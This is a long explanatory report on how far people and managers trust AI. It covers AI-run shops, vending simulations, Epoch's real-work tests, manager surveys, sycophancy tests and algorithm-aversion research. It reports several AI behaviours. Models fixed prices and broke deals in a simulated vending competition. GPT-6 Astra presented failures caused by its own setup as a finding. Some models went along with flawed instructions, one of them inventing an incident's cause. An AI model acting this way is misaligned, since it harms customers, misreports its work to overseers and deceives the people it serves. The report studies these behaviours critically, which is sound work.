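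After some months, Anthropic staff tired of pressing for deals from Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in their office, and having it there came to seem surprisingly normal. This suggests familiarity but is little evidence of trust, because customers risked only a few dollars on a snack and Anthropic still made Claudius check with a person before buying anything from suppliers.

### Vending machines and shops in 2026

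Simulations let researchers repeat the test with many models. In Vending-Bench 2, another Andon Labs project, an AI agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. It has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is how much money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, based on roughly $206 a day for 302 days. This estimate doesn't depend on a human player having earned that much.

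In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the figures are not directly comparable because competition for the same customers reduces what each machine can earn.

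The models also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Distill Intelligence, a website that tracks AI companies, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs on Vending-Bench and still performed worse than expected. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries. If all three machines charged $3 for a drink instead of $2, each might earn more, and the agreement would be scored as good management. The benchmark measures how much money an agent makes and does not account for decisions that an honest owner would want to reverse. These agents were willing to overcharge customers, unlike Claudius, which gave away too much because it tried to please them.

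Andon Labs has also tested agents in real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People could help with ordering and physical tasks for a fee. Two later agents, Luna and Mona, have managed physical retail businesses. According to Distill Intelligence, Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales, closed deals with other businesses and hosted events. It lost money on one event in exchange for publicity.

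These sales show that some customers will buy from a business that AI runs, but not what customers or staff think of its decisions. Some customers may have come for the novelty. A better test would be to open two similar shops, one run by a person and the other by an AI, and compare complaints, repeat visits and how long employees stay. It would also help to vary what customers know about who is in charge, as Tong and colleagues did with call-centre feedback.

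### New problems with checkable answers

Recent mathematics is strong evidence that AI can succeed at something new, despite failures such as GPT-4o's dismissal and Claudius's onion contract. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No one could have copied the answer from past cases. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

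A reliable check makes it possible to benefit from a large number of bad attempts. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, a system that makes 500 independent attempts has over a 99% chance of being right at least once. A proof checker can reject the failures and keep the success. Without a check, someone would have to pick one of the 500 answers, and a random choice would be right only 1% of the time. A shop can't try 500 prices on the same customer, and by the time a carmaker learns that it expanded too fast, it may be bankrupt.

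Games show something similar, because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic level. It won 35% at the hardest level of a 2026 sequel, about which models knew much less. The model could clearly play a game it had seen little of before, though top human players win an estimated 95% of games at that level.

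AI agents can fail even when they can measure their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a new way of training AI models. Their ideas had to match the gains from a recent technique that human researchers had invented and the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments to test each idea, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15% of the improvement. In the formula, checking helps little if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is tiny. If p is 1 in 100,000, 500 attempts have only a 0.5% chance of success. Machine learning experiments are also much slower and more expensive than checking a line of proof, so n, the number of attempts, is smaller.

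Experience can raise p if a system learns from its failures, but models seem to be weak at this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found little evidence that models improved when they repeatedly played the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Claudius also resumed its discounts after agreeing to stop them.

### Ambiguous work without an answer key

Most office work can't be checked by software the way Lean checks proofs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. In the October 2026 round, each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, without human help. It was given a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Staff then marked the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's.

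Epoch published the latest results in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score similarly on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

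An 82% score does not mean that a firm could save 82% of an employee's time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that the missing requirements may be the hardest ones, and that someone still has to find and correct every mistake. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could use, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures, which its own setup had caused, as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion might well have believed it. Such errors make perceived quality higher than measured quality, the reverse of what happened with PSG's AI interviews.

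It is hard to check whether the key finding has been picked out, because many true statements can be useless. Suppose a shop's sales fell by 10% last month and its owner wants to know why. The records may show that sales fell most on Tuesdays, among new customers and for cold drinks. A program could confirm all three statements, but the owner needs to know which one matters. That depends on facts outside the sales records, such as the weather, a café that has just opened across the road and what the owner is willing to change. Two experienced managers could disagree about which one matters and never find out who was right.

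Making more attempts helps little here unless the system can recognise the best one. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a manager who has to choose between proposals. A similar weakness may limit AI in science. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research that was less original than people's and still needed human guidance. This is compatible with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had already chosen that question and agreed on what would count as an answer.

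Epoch's tests are limited evidence about management. They cover a few tasks at one research organisation, which set its own standard. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, so the models' failure on every remaining task partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. The models also had to get everything right in one attempt, whereas a new employee can normally ask questions and revise a draft.

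AI is also improving at ambiguous work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges consider an AI's work on a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural design, at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It still fails far too often for a client to accept its work unchecked, but the sixfold increase suggests that ambiguity may not be a permanent barrier.

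A business can sometimes find a quick way to check an ambiguous decision. Claudius had to guess how many people wanted metal cubes, and guessed badly. Once it could take pre-orders and collect payment before buying stock, it could measure demand at little risk. Mona's loss-making event is harder to assess, because new customers might come months later or for other reasons. Mona could ask them how they had heard of the business, or compare sales after events with sales after ordinary weeks. The head of GPT-4o's imaginary car company could not have run a similar trial to learn how much cash to keep for a pandemic that had not yet happened.

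## Managers taking AI advice and handing over tasks

In most firms, managers decide which tasks to hand over to AI and when to follow its advice, so their trust in it strongly affects how it is used. Two surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on how much managers trust AI. German managers were reluctant to give it work that needs judgment, while about a third of American managers and executives who use AI said they trusted it more than their own judgment.

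### Standardised and complex tasks in German firms

ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, posts a one-page questionnaire to the heads of German companies every quarter. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) used the summer 2026 edition to run an experiment. They received answers from 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy, about one in eight of those contacted. In an earlier edition, 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members.

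The managers imagined that their firm needed extra long-term capacity for tasks that entry-level employees typically do. Each firm was randomly assigned one of two versions of the form, which differed only in how they described these tasks. In 730 firms, the form described them as standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. In the other 705, it described tasks that required "professional judgement, contextual knowledge, and independent problem-solving", such as preparing individual recommendations.

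Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.21 for standardised tasks and about 2.7 for complex ones, a gap of 0.54 points after adjusting for differences between firms and respondents. They also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's results critically, which averaged 4.32 out of 5 for standardised tasks and 0.15 points more for complex ones. This rating had little room to rise because managers wanted a human check even on data maintenance.

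Managers therefore distinguish between tasks much as Lee's participants did, although they were choosing a tool rather than imagining being judged by one. The experiment cannot show which feature of the complex tasks deterred them. Contextual knowledge is largely private information, which AI might lack. Professional judgment could mean finding the right answer or choosing between competing interests, and the examples mostly suggest the first. The result is therefore better evidence of how managers respond when AI may lack relevant facts than of how they respond when a decision involves disputed values.

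The type of task also explained only about 4% of the variation in managers' willingness to use AI. Managers who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.39 points higher on willingness than the rest, and each additional kind of AI application in the firm was associated with another 0.26 points. Together, these differences are larger than the effect of task complexity. They are only correlations, and managers who like AI will use it more. But complexity reduced willingness by a similar amount among frequent and infrequent users, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove its effect.

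The experiment measured stated intentions, not actual hiring or software purchases. Rost and Stephany point out that real decisions also depend on wages, the cost of the system and who applies. Willingness to use AI also reflects more than trust. A manager might think AI could handle complex enquiries well and still hire a junior, because the firm will need an experienced specialist in ten years. ZEW surveys many of the same firms repeatedly, so it could later compare managers' 2026 answers with whom they hired.

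### Executives who trust AI over themselves

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of the 503 executives and 34.8% of the 1,547 managers trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of the 2,952 employees who managed nobody.

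*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that executives were more than twice as likely as other workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, describes a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzes her on it, even though she has spent weeks on it and has context that ChatGPT lacks.

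Executives were more likely than workers to say they always or usually check the facts in an AI's output before using it (81% against 71%). But they were also 3.3 times as likely to use outputs they doubted, which Elliott attributes to their having less fear of losing their jobs over a mistake. Checking offers little protection if people find a problem and use the output anyway. The 3.3 ratio doesn't show how common it is for either group to use outputs they doubt.

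Elliott thinks the biggest reason for the gap in trust may be the pressure on many leaders to move fast and appear to have all the answers. He adds that AI is good at the summaries and broad answers leaders often need, while other employees deal with specific problems that expose its weaknesses. Executives may therefore trust AI more partly because they see fewer of its failures. For example, an executive who asks for the main points of a 60-page contract will probably get a good summary, but the employee who has to apply clause 14 to an unusual delivery is more likely to notice that the summary left out an exception.

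Executives also use AI more. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, found in surveys of more than 30,000 American employees that, by early 2026, a little over 40% of senior leaders and a little over 20% of employees without management duties used AI frequently. Charter surveyed only AI users, but this included both daily and occasional users. Comparing executives with other employees who use AI equally often would show how much rank itself matters.

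### How the two surveys fit together

The German managers considered handing over a whole category of work for the long term. Charter's respondents compared AI with their own judgment on work decisions in general, and many may have been thinking of a summary or a second opinion. Undoing the replacement of a job with software is slower and more expensive than discarding a bad suggestion.

The numbers also conflict less than they first appear to. About a third of Charter's managers and executives said they trusted AI more than themselves. In Rost and Stephany's German experiment, the average answer for complex tasks was about 2.7, which is what the average would be if a third of managers answered 4 and the rest answered 2. Both countries could therefore have a large minority of enthusiasts and a cautious majority. Charter also surveyed only people who use AI at work, and the German results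 suggest that people who don't are less willing to rely on it.

The German managers thought it very important for a person to review an AI's work, but a review is useful only if the reviewer is prepared to disagree with the AI. A manager who trusts AI over their own judgment may approve whatever it produces. The two surveys had different respondents, so they don't show how many managers value human review but would defer to the AI when reviewing its work.

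Managers may be more cautious about AI in practice than in what they say. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites research in which managers gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 25% to 30% in the final decision. People give another person's advice about the same weight. The retail managers who overrode software's stock and price recommendations often trusted it too little.

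In EconoTimes' *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions* (2026), a director at the software company Confluent cites figures that suggest more deference, including that 70% of leaders second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with AI. Confluent sells tools for handling real-time data, so it benefits if companies worry about the data their AI uses. Second-guessing is also sensible, because a manager should be less sure after disagreeing with an adviser who is right as often as they are. Over-reliance begins when the manager gives way without considering who is more likely to be right.

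### Trust in an agent, a person or a team

A manager can also have a person and an AI do a task together. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker or a team of both to do various tasks. The participants were not chosen for being managers. Each rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life and work. On a five-point scale, trust in the team averaged 3.43, about the same as trust in a human worker alone (3.41) and higher than trust in an AI agent alone (3.02).

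Participants also rated how much of each task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything). Travel had the highest average, 2.40, compared with 1.96 for workplace tasks and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Participants chose to hand over the entire task in 25% of answers about communication, but only 11% of those about workplace tasks. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, by about 0.47 points for each additional point of trust.

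Many participants wrote that they wanted an agent to do most of the work but leave the important decisions to them, which Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. One wanted an AI to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". However, participants explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override the AI's actions in only 8.8% of the comments, while they asked it to carry out the task itself in 48%.

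The German managers rated human review above four out of five when asked about it directly, but Wheeler's participants rarely brought it up themselves. Some may have taken it for granted, but an agent that can send emails and spend money may act without review unless someone sets a limit. A manager who wants to approve every refund above $200 needs to say so before the agent starts work.

### Consultants and shopkeepers with GPT-4

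In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether professionals benefit from relying on AI. They gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, while the others worked without AI. When the first version of their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), appeared in September 2023, there was almost no rigorous field evidence on AI and professional work, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

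On 18 realistic tasks, such as developing a product and planning its launch, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. The quality of their work was over 40% higher. Consultants who had started below average improved by 43% and the rest by 17%.

The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with what people had said in interviews. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. One of those two groups had also received an introduction to writing prompts. Access to GPT-4 roughly doubled the error rate in one group and more than doubled it in the other.

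GPT-4 helped with creative work that had no single right answer but misled people on a problem that did have one, which doesn't fit the distinction the German managers made. A manager who trusted it only with clear, checkable questions would have refused useful help with the creative work and accepted bad advice on the problem. Current models are much stronger and might well solve the 2023 case, but they will fail at other tasks, and managers may again be unable to predict which ones.

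Better text is itself a better result for consultants, who are paid for the documents they produce, but business owners have to act on what they read. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business adviser, then compared revenues and profits. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically significant average effect. However, the AI made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

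The weaker consultants had gained most from GPT-4, but the weaker entrepreneurs did worse with AI advice. The difference between stronger and weaker entrepreneurs came from which advice they chose to follow, and did not seem to come from their questions or the advice they received.

Suppose an AI suggests that a shopkeeper either cut prices by 10% or call customers who have stopped coming. The shop buys flour for 80 shillings a bag and sells it for 100, so the price cut would halve the profit on each bag from 20 shillings to 10. The owner would then have to sell twice as many bags to earn the same amount. An owner who works this out will make the calls, while one who doesn't may cut prices and lose money, though the cut would suit a shop with bigger margins. The owners got options from the AI but still had to supply what the economists call judgment.

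More recent research also finds uneven gains from AI. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite field experiments, including Ju and Aral (2026), in which people working with AI were up to 50% more productive than those without it. Those gains came in well-defined tasks with plenty of information. AI did less well where the work depended on perception or on knowledge that is hard to put into words.

### Advice on ambiguous problems

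Managers often ask AI vague or contradictory questions. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 management scenarios, from long-term strategy to daily operations, and hid three ambiguities in each. In one, a company had to decide how to launch an AI companion that made its users emotionally dependent. Its constitution prohibited features that cause dependency, but its new investor wanted people to use the product every day. The launch also depended on the unstated outcome of a safety summit, and "broad market adoption" was undefined.

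Four models from 2025 found between 83% (DeepSeek 3.2) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the ambiguities after reading definitions and examples of each type. They were good at detecting contradictions and undefined goals, but worse at detecting sentences with two readings. For example, an order to review "all new and underperforming channels" could mean channels that are both new and underperforming, or every channel that is either. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the models were told that each task contained exactly three ambiguities, whereas managers asking for advice don't usually mention that their question is unclear.

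Three management academics then answered Gemini's clarifying questions, and Gemini recommended a decision with none, two or all three of the ambiguities resolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. With all three resolved, the score for meeting the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, and the reasoning also improved. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since a model can't reliably meet constraints it hasn't been given.

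Clarification did not significantly change how easy the plans looked to carry out, so a manager would receive an equally practical-looking plan whether Gemini had the relevant facts or had guessed them. Both before and after clarification, Gemini recommended launching the AI companion more slowly, with limits to protect users. Before clarification, though, its argument relied partly on a guess about what the summit would decide. A manager would learn more by asking which claims were assumptions than by judging how complete the plan looked.

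Practising managers rated the advice higher than Claude did. Sixteen of them gave the decisions for ten scenarios an average of 4.58, compared with Claude's 3.53. The gap was widest for respecting constraints, where the managers gave 4.66 and Claude gave 3.20. Managers may overlook broken constraints in a confident plan, or Claude may mark too harshly. The managers also ranked the decisions very differently from one another. Ozturk Birim and colleagues used the ratings mainly to check whether Claude ranked the decisions in a similar order to the managers' average, and it did. Counting the broken constraints in each plan would show whose scores were more accurate.

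### Advisers that agree too readily

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Claudius showed something similar when it gave discounts to customers who pressed for them. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested for sycophancy by adding a flawed instruction to three of their scenarios.

| Flawed instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
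|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 100 users in the first month as broad adoption of a global product | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Move half of all bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales | Noted the problem but complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invent a cause for an incident to meet a customer's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

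DeepSeek's response to the last instruction included dismissing an entire night-shift team. One scenario for each kind of flaw is too few to rank the models, and newer versions have since appeared. Still, three of the four models accepted the silly target, which was the mildest mistake and probably the one a well-meaning manager is most likely to make.

Sycophancy makes an AI's approval less informative. Let p be the share of a manager's plans that are sound, a the chance that the AI endorses a sound plan, and b the chance that it endorses a bad one. The chance that an endorsed plan is sound is

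p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Suppose 60% of the plans are sound and the AI endorses 95% of those. If it also endorses 20% of the bad plans, its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound from 60% to 88%. If it endorses 90% of the bad plans, its endorsement raises the chance only to 61%. The manager may feel equally reassured by the endorsement in both cases.

This also complicates Charter's question. An executive who describes a favourite plan to an AI and gets agreement may report trusting the AI, when it has mostly restated the executive's own opinion in better prose. The finance chief in Elliott's example could have the same problem if the request to ChatGPT revealed a low opinion of the campaign.

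Managers can reduce the risk by asking for advice before they reveal their preference, and by writing down their own answer first so they can see how much the AI changed it. The aluminium retailer's salespeople did the latter when they entered a price before seeing the model's. A firm could also estimate b by giving the AI deliberately flawed plans and counting how many it endorses, much as it could test the people who review dismissals.

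## Why trust follows the type of task

German managers were more willing to give AI standardised work than complex work, and Lee's participants trusted an algorithm to assign maintenance jobs but not to rate employees. Neither experiment shows why, because the tasks differed in several ways. The reason matters to an employer that wants staff to use a system, because proof of accuracy should help if people doubt the system's ability but will do little if they want a human to be accountable for the decision.

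### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, proposed that people trust algorithms less with tasks they see as subjective. They defined a subjective task as one that is open to interpretation and depends on opinion or intuition, and an objective task as one that deals with measurable facts. Consumers thought algorithms were better than human experts at data analysis and giving directions, which they saw as objective, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners, which they saw as subjective.

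The researchers ran four online studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. One field study used four Facebook ads, each offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. Their own summary, *Let the Machine Decide*, reports that 2.1% of people clicked on the human's ad for dating advice and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

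The other field study advertised only algorithmic dating advice. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that one ad just offered the advice, while a second added that studies show "objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". The second ad attracted more clicks. Both offered the same service, so the result suggests that trust depends partly on how people think a task works. Staff might similarly accept promotion software more readily if their employer describes promotion as a matter of sales records instead of potential.

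People seem to distrust algorithms with subjective tasks largely because they think such tasks need human abilities that algorithms lack. In an online experiment on predicting a stock index, some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on an algorithm averaged 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. Among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the averages were closer, at 0.40 and 0.36.

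The Facebook results are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment with as many participants would be, because Facebook's software chooses who sees each ad, so two ads can reach different kinds of people. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that compared ads this way and found that most were wrongly presented as randomized experiments. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025) examined 181,890 of these ad comparisons and found clear differences between the audiences. If Facebook showed the ad about quantifiable data to more people who like numbers, that could explain some of the extra clicks. The stock-index experiment did not have this problem.

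### Capability and personalization

A task can be objective and still feel personal. A formula might accurately predict which employees will do well after a transfer, yet an employee with a sick parent may not want a formula to decide who moves. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed the Capability–Personalization Framework. It holds that people prefer AI to humans only if they think AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require treating a person's circumstances as unique.

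The researchers tested the theory with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It covered 163 studies and over 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated how capable people would think AI was in each context and how much personalization it called for. The researchers then divided the contexts into four groups.

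The table shows the average effect in each group, excluding eight outliers, with a management decision as an example. The effects are Cohen's d, the difference between reactions to AI and to humans divided by the standard deviation. Positive values mean that people preferred AI.

| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | Forecasting next month's milk sales (d = 0.27) | Matching each employee with training courses (d = −0.43) |
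| AI does not seem more capable | Deciding whether to enter a foreign market (d = −0.47) | Supporting a bereaved employee (d = −0.36) |

A d of 0.27 is fairly small. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of people rating AI would rate it above the average rating for humans, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Results also varied widely within each group. For contexts like the milk forecast, the researchers expect the true effect in 80% of similar new studies to lie between −0.14 and 0.67, so people would sometimes prefer a human even in these contexts.

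Under the framework, executives could become more willing to use AI for market entry decisions if they see evidence that it forecasts foreign sales well. But evidence that AI chooses suitable training courses might not persuade employees who think their career plans are unusual, and they may want to explain those plans first.

It is less clear that the coders' ratings explain trust. As in Lee's pilot survey, rating how capable AI seems at a task is close to rating how much people trust it with that task, so a link between the two does not show why people hold either view.

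The ratings of personalization are more informative, because they reveal a pattern that capability alone can't explain. Where AI seemed more capable, people preferred it for impersonal tasks but preferred humans for personal ones. Where AI did not seem more capable, the need for personalization made little difference. However, only 14 samples covered personal tasks where AI seemed more capable. The contexts also differed in other ways, such as the stakes, so the comparison does not prove that personalization caused the change in preference.

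The same task can also seem personal to one person and impersonal to another. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking résumés as an impersonal task that AI does better, while the applicants see it as very personal. A single rating for "screening résumés" misses this difference. The difference may help explain why managers introduce systems that the people affected dislike.

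Qin and colleagues also tried two alternative ratings, with thirteen coders judging how much each context involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotions. Among contexts with little need for personalization, the average effect was −0.20 for more analytical tasks and 0.08 for less analytical ones. That difference could be due to chance, but reactions should have been more favourable in the more analytical contexts if people mainly trusted AI with logical tasks. Where AI seemed capable, people reacted about as well to it in emotional contexts as in unemotional ones.

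This is evidence against a simple division between logical and emotional work, though it does not directly test Castelo and colleagues' idea. Choosing a company's strategy takes a lot of reasoning but involves few measurable facts, so it could be both analytical and subjective. The meta-analysis also includes the experiments by Lee, Nagtegaal, and Castelo and colleagues, so it is not independent of them.

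### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Trust can also change while the task stays the same. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how well real business students had done, based on application details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before choosing between the model's forecasts and their own, some participants saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own results, some saw both and some saw neither.

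Each participant then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus. For ten more students, the bonus paid $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, and the participants' own $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. They also had less confidence in it. Those who saw only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among those who saw no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

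Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies, including two in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. In that task, human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the human and model results saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results, although the difference was not statistically significant in one study. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

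This explanation predicts the most distrust where feedback is quick. A manager who orders milk sees the forecast's errors every week, while a rejected applicant rarely learns whether the system chose badly. Seeing errors may therefore help explain why the car-parts merchants overrode their tool so often, but it can't explain why Lee's participants distrusted a hiring algorithm they had never seen make a mistake.

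Giving people some control can reduce the problem. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers let people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. Participants were more satisfied with the process and more likely to use an algorithm again, and the size of the allowed adjustments made little difference. For example, a retailer might let managers change each recommended order by up to 5%, which would limit the damage from bad overrides.

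### The hope of a perfect answer

People may also reject algorithms when an outcome is hard to predict, even if no forecaster could do better. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine experiments on this with 4,820 people, which found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 units feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12 units.

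This can make a less accurate forecaster look better. Suppose people's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size. A system that always misses demand by 4 units causes a displeasure of √4 = 2. A manager who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 units the other half has a larger average error, 5 units, but causes an average displeasure of only (0 + √10) ÷ 2, or about 1.6. Someone who wants to minimise displeasure would choose the manager.

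The chance of a near-perfect forecast falls as a task becomes less predictable. A system whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units will be within one unit of the truth about 38% of the time, but only about 8% of the time if the standard deviation is 10. Dietvorst and Bharti varied the uncertainty of a task while the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts as uncertainty rose. Some did so even though they recognised the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts had a better chance of being exactly right.

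Managers' targets can have a similar effect. In another experiment, people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to their own forecasts, even when they expected the algorithm to do better. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people ask whether an algorithm will meet a target when they should ask whether it will beat human judgment. A sales director who wants forecasts within 2% might reject a system that is usually 5% out and keep using a team that is usually 8% out.

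This may be one reason why people distrust AI with novel decisions, which are often unpredictable. But participants in the experiments had no way to beat the algorithm, because the remaining uncertainty was pure chance. A manager in a firm may have private information that reduces the uncertainty, as the car-parts merchants seem to have had about products with growing sales. Rejecting an algorithm in uncertain conditions is therefore sometimes right.

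### Why other experiments found a preference for algorithms

Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's, even when predicting romantic attraction. The 286 participants predicted how a person called Julia or Mike would rate a possible date, then received advice. They gave the advice a weight of 38% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 26% if they thought it came from 48 other people. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict this result. On average, the academics expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

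The difference in task may explain why this result differs from that of the Facebook ads, where people preferred a human's dating advice. Logg and colleagues' participants were predicting a stranger's ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, and the alternative to the algorithm was the average guess of other strangers. Only dating advice clearly calls for personalization, because someone looking for it wants help with their own life and may imagine a thoughtful adviser who asks questions.

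The results also depend on what people compare the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and had participants choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Nobody in their version had seen how the algorithm performed.

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Had people seen the algorithm's errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Another participant | No | 88% chose the algorithm |
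| Logg and colleagues | Their own estimate | No | 66% chose the algorithm |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Their own or another participant's forecasts | Yes | Most chose the human |

The two teams' findings are therefore compatible. People may trust an algorithm they have not seen fail, trust it less when the alternative is their own judgment, and stop using it after seeing it make mistakes. The starting level of trust also varies. In Dietvorst and colleagues' version of the airline task, people who had not seen the model's results showed little preference between the model and their own judgment.

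Expertise also affects trust. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Among people who received an algorithm's advice, members of the public forecast more accurately than the professionals.

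Experienced managers usually have expertise, memories of the system's failures and an answer of their own. Participants in vignette experiments seldom have any of these, so the type of task may affect trust less at work than in those experiments.

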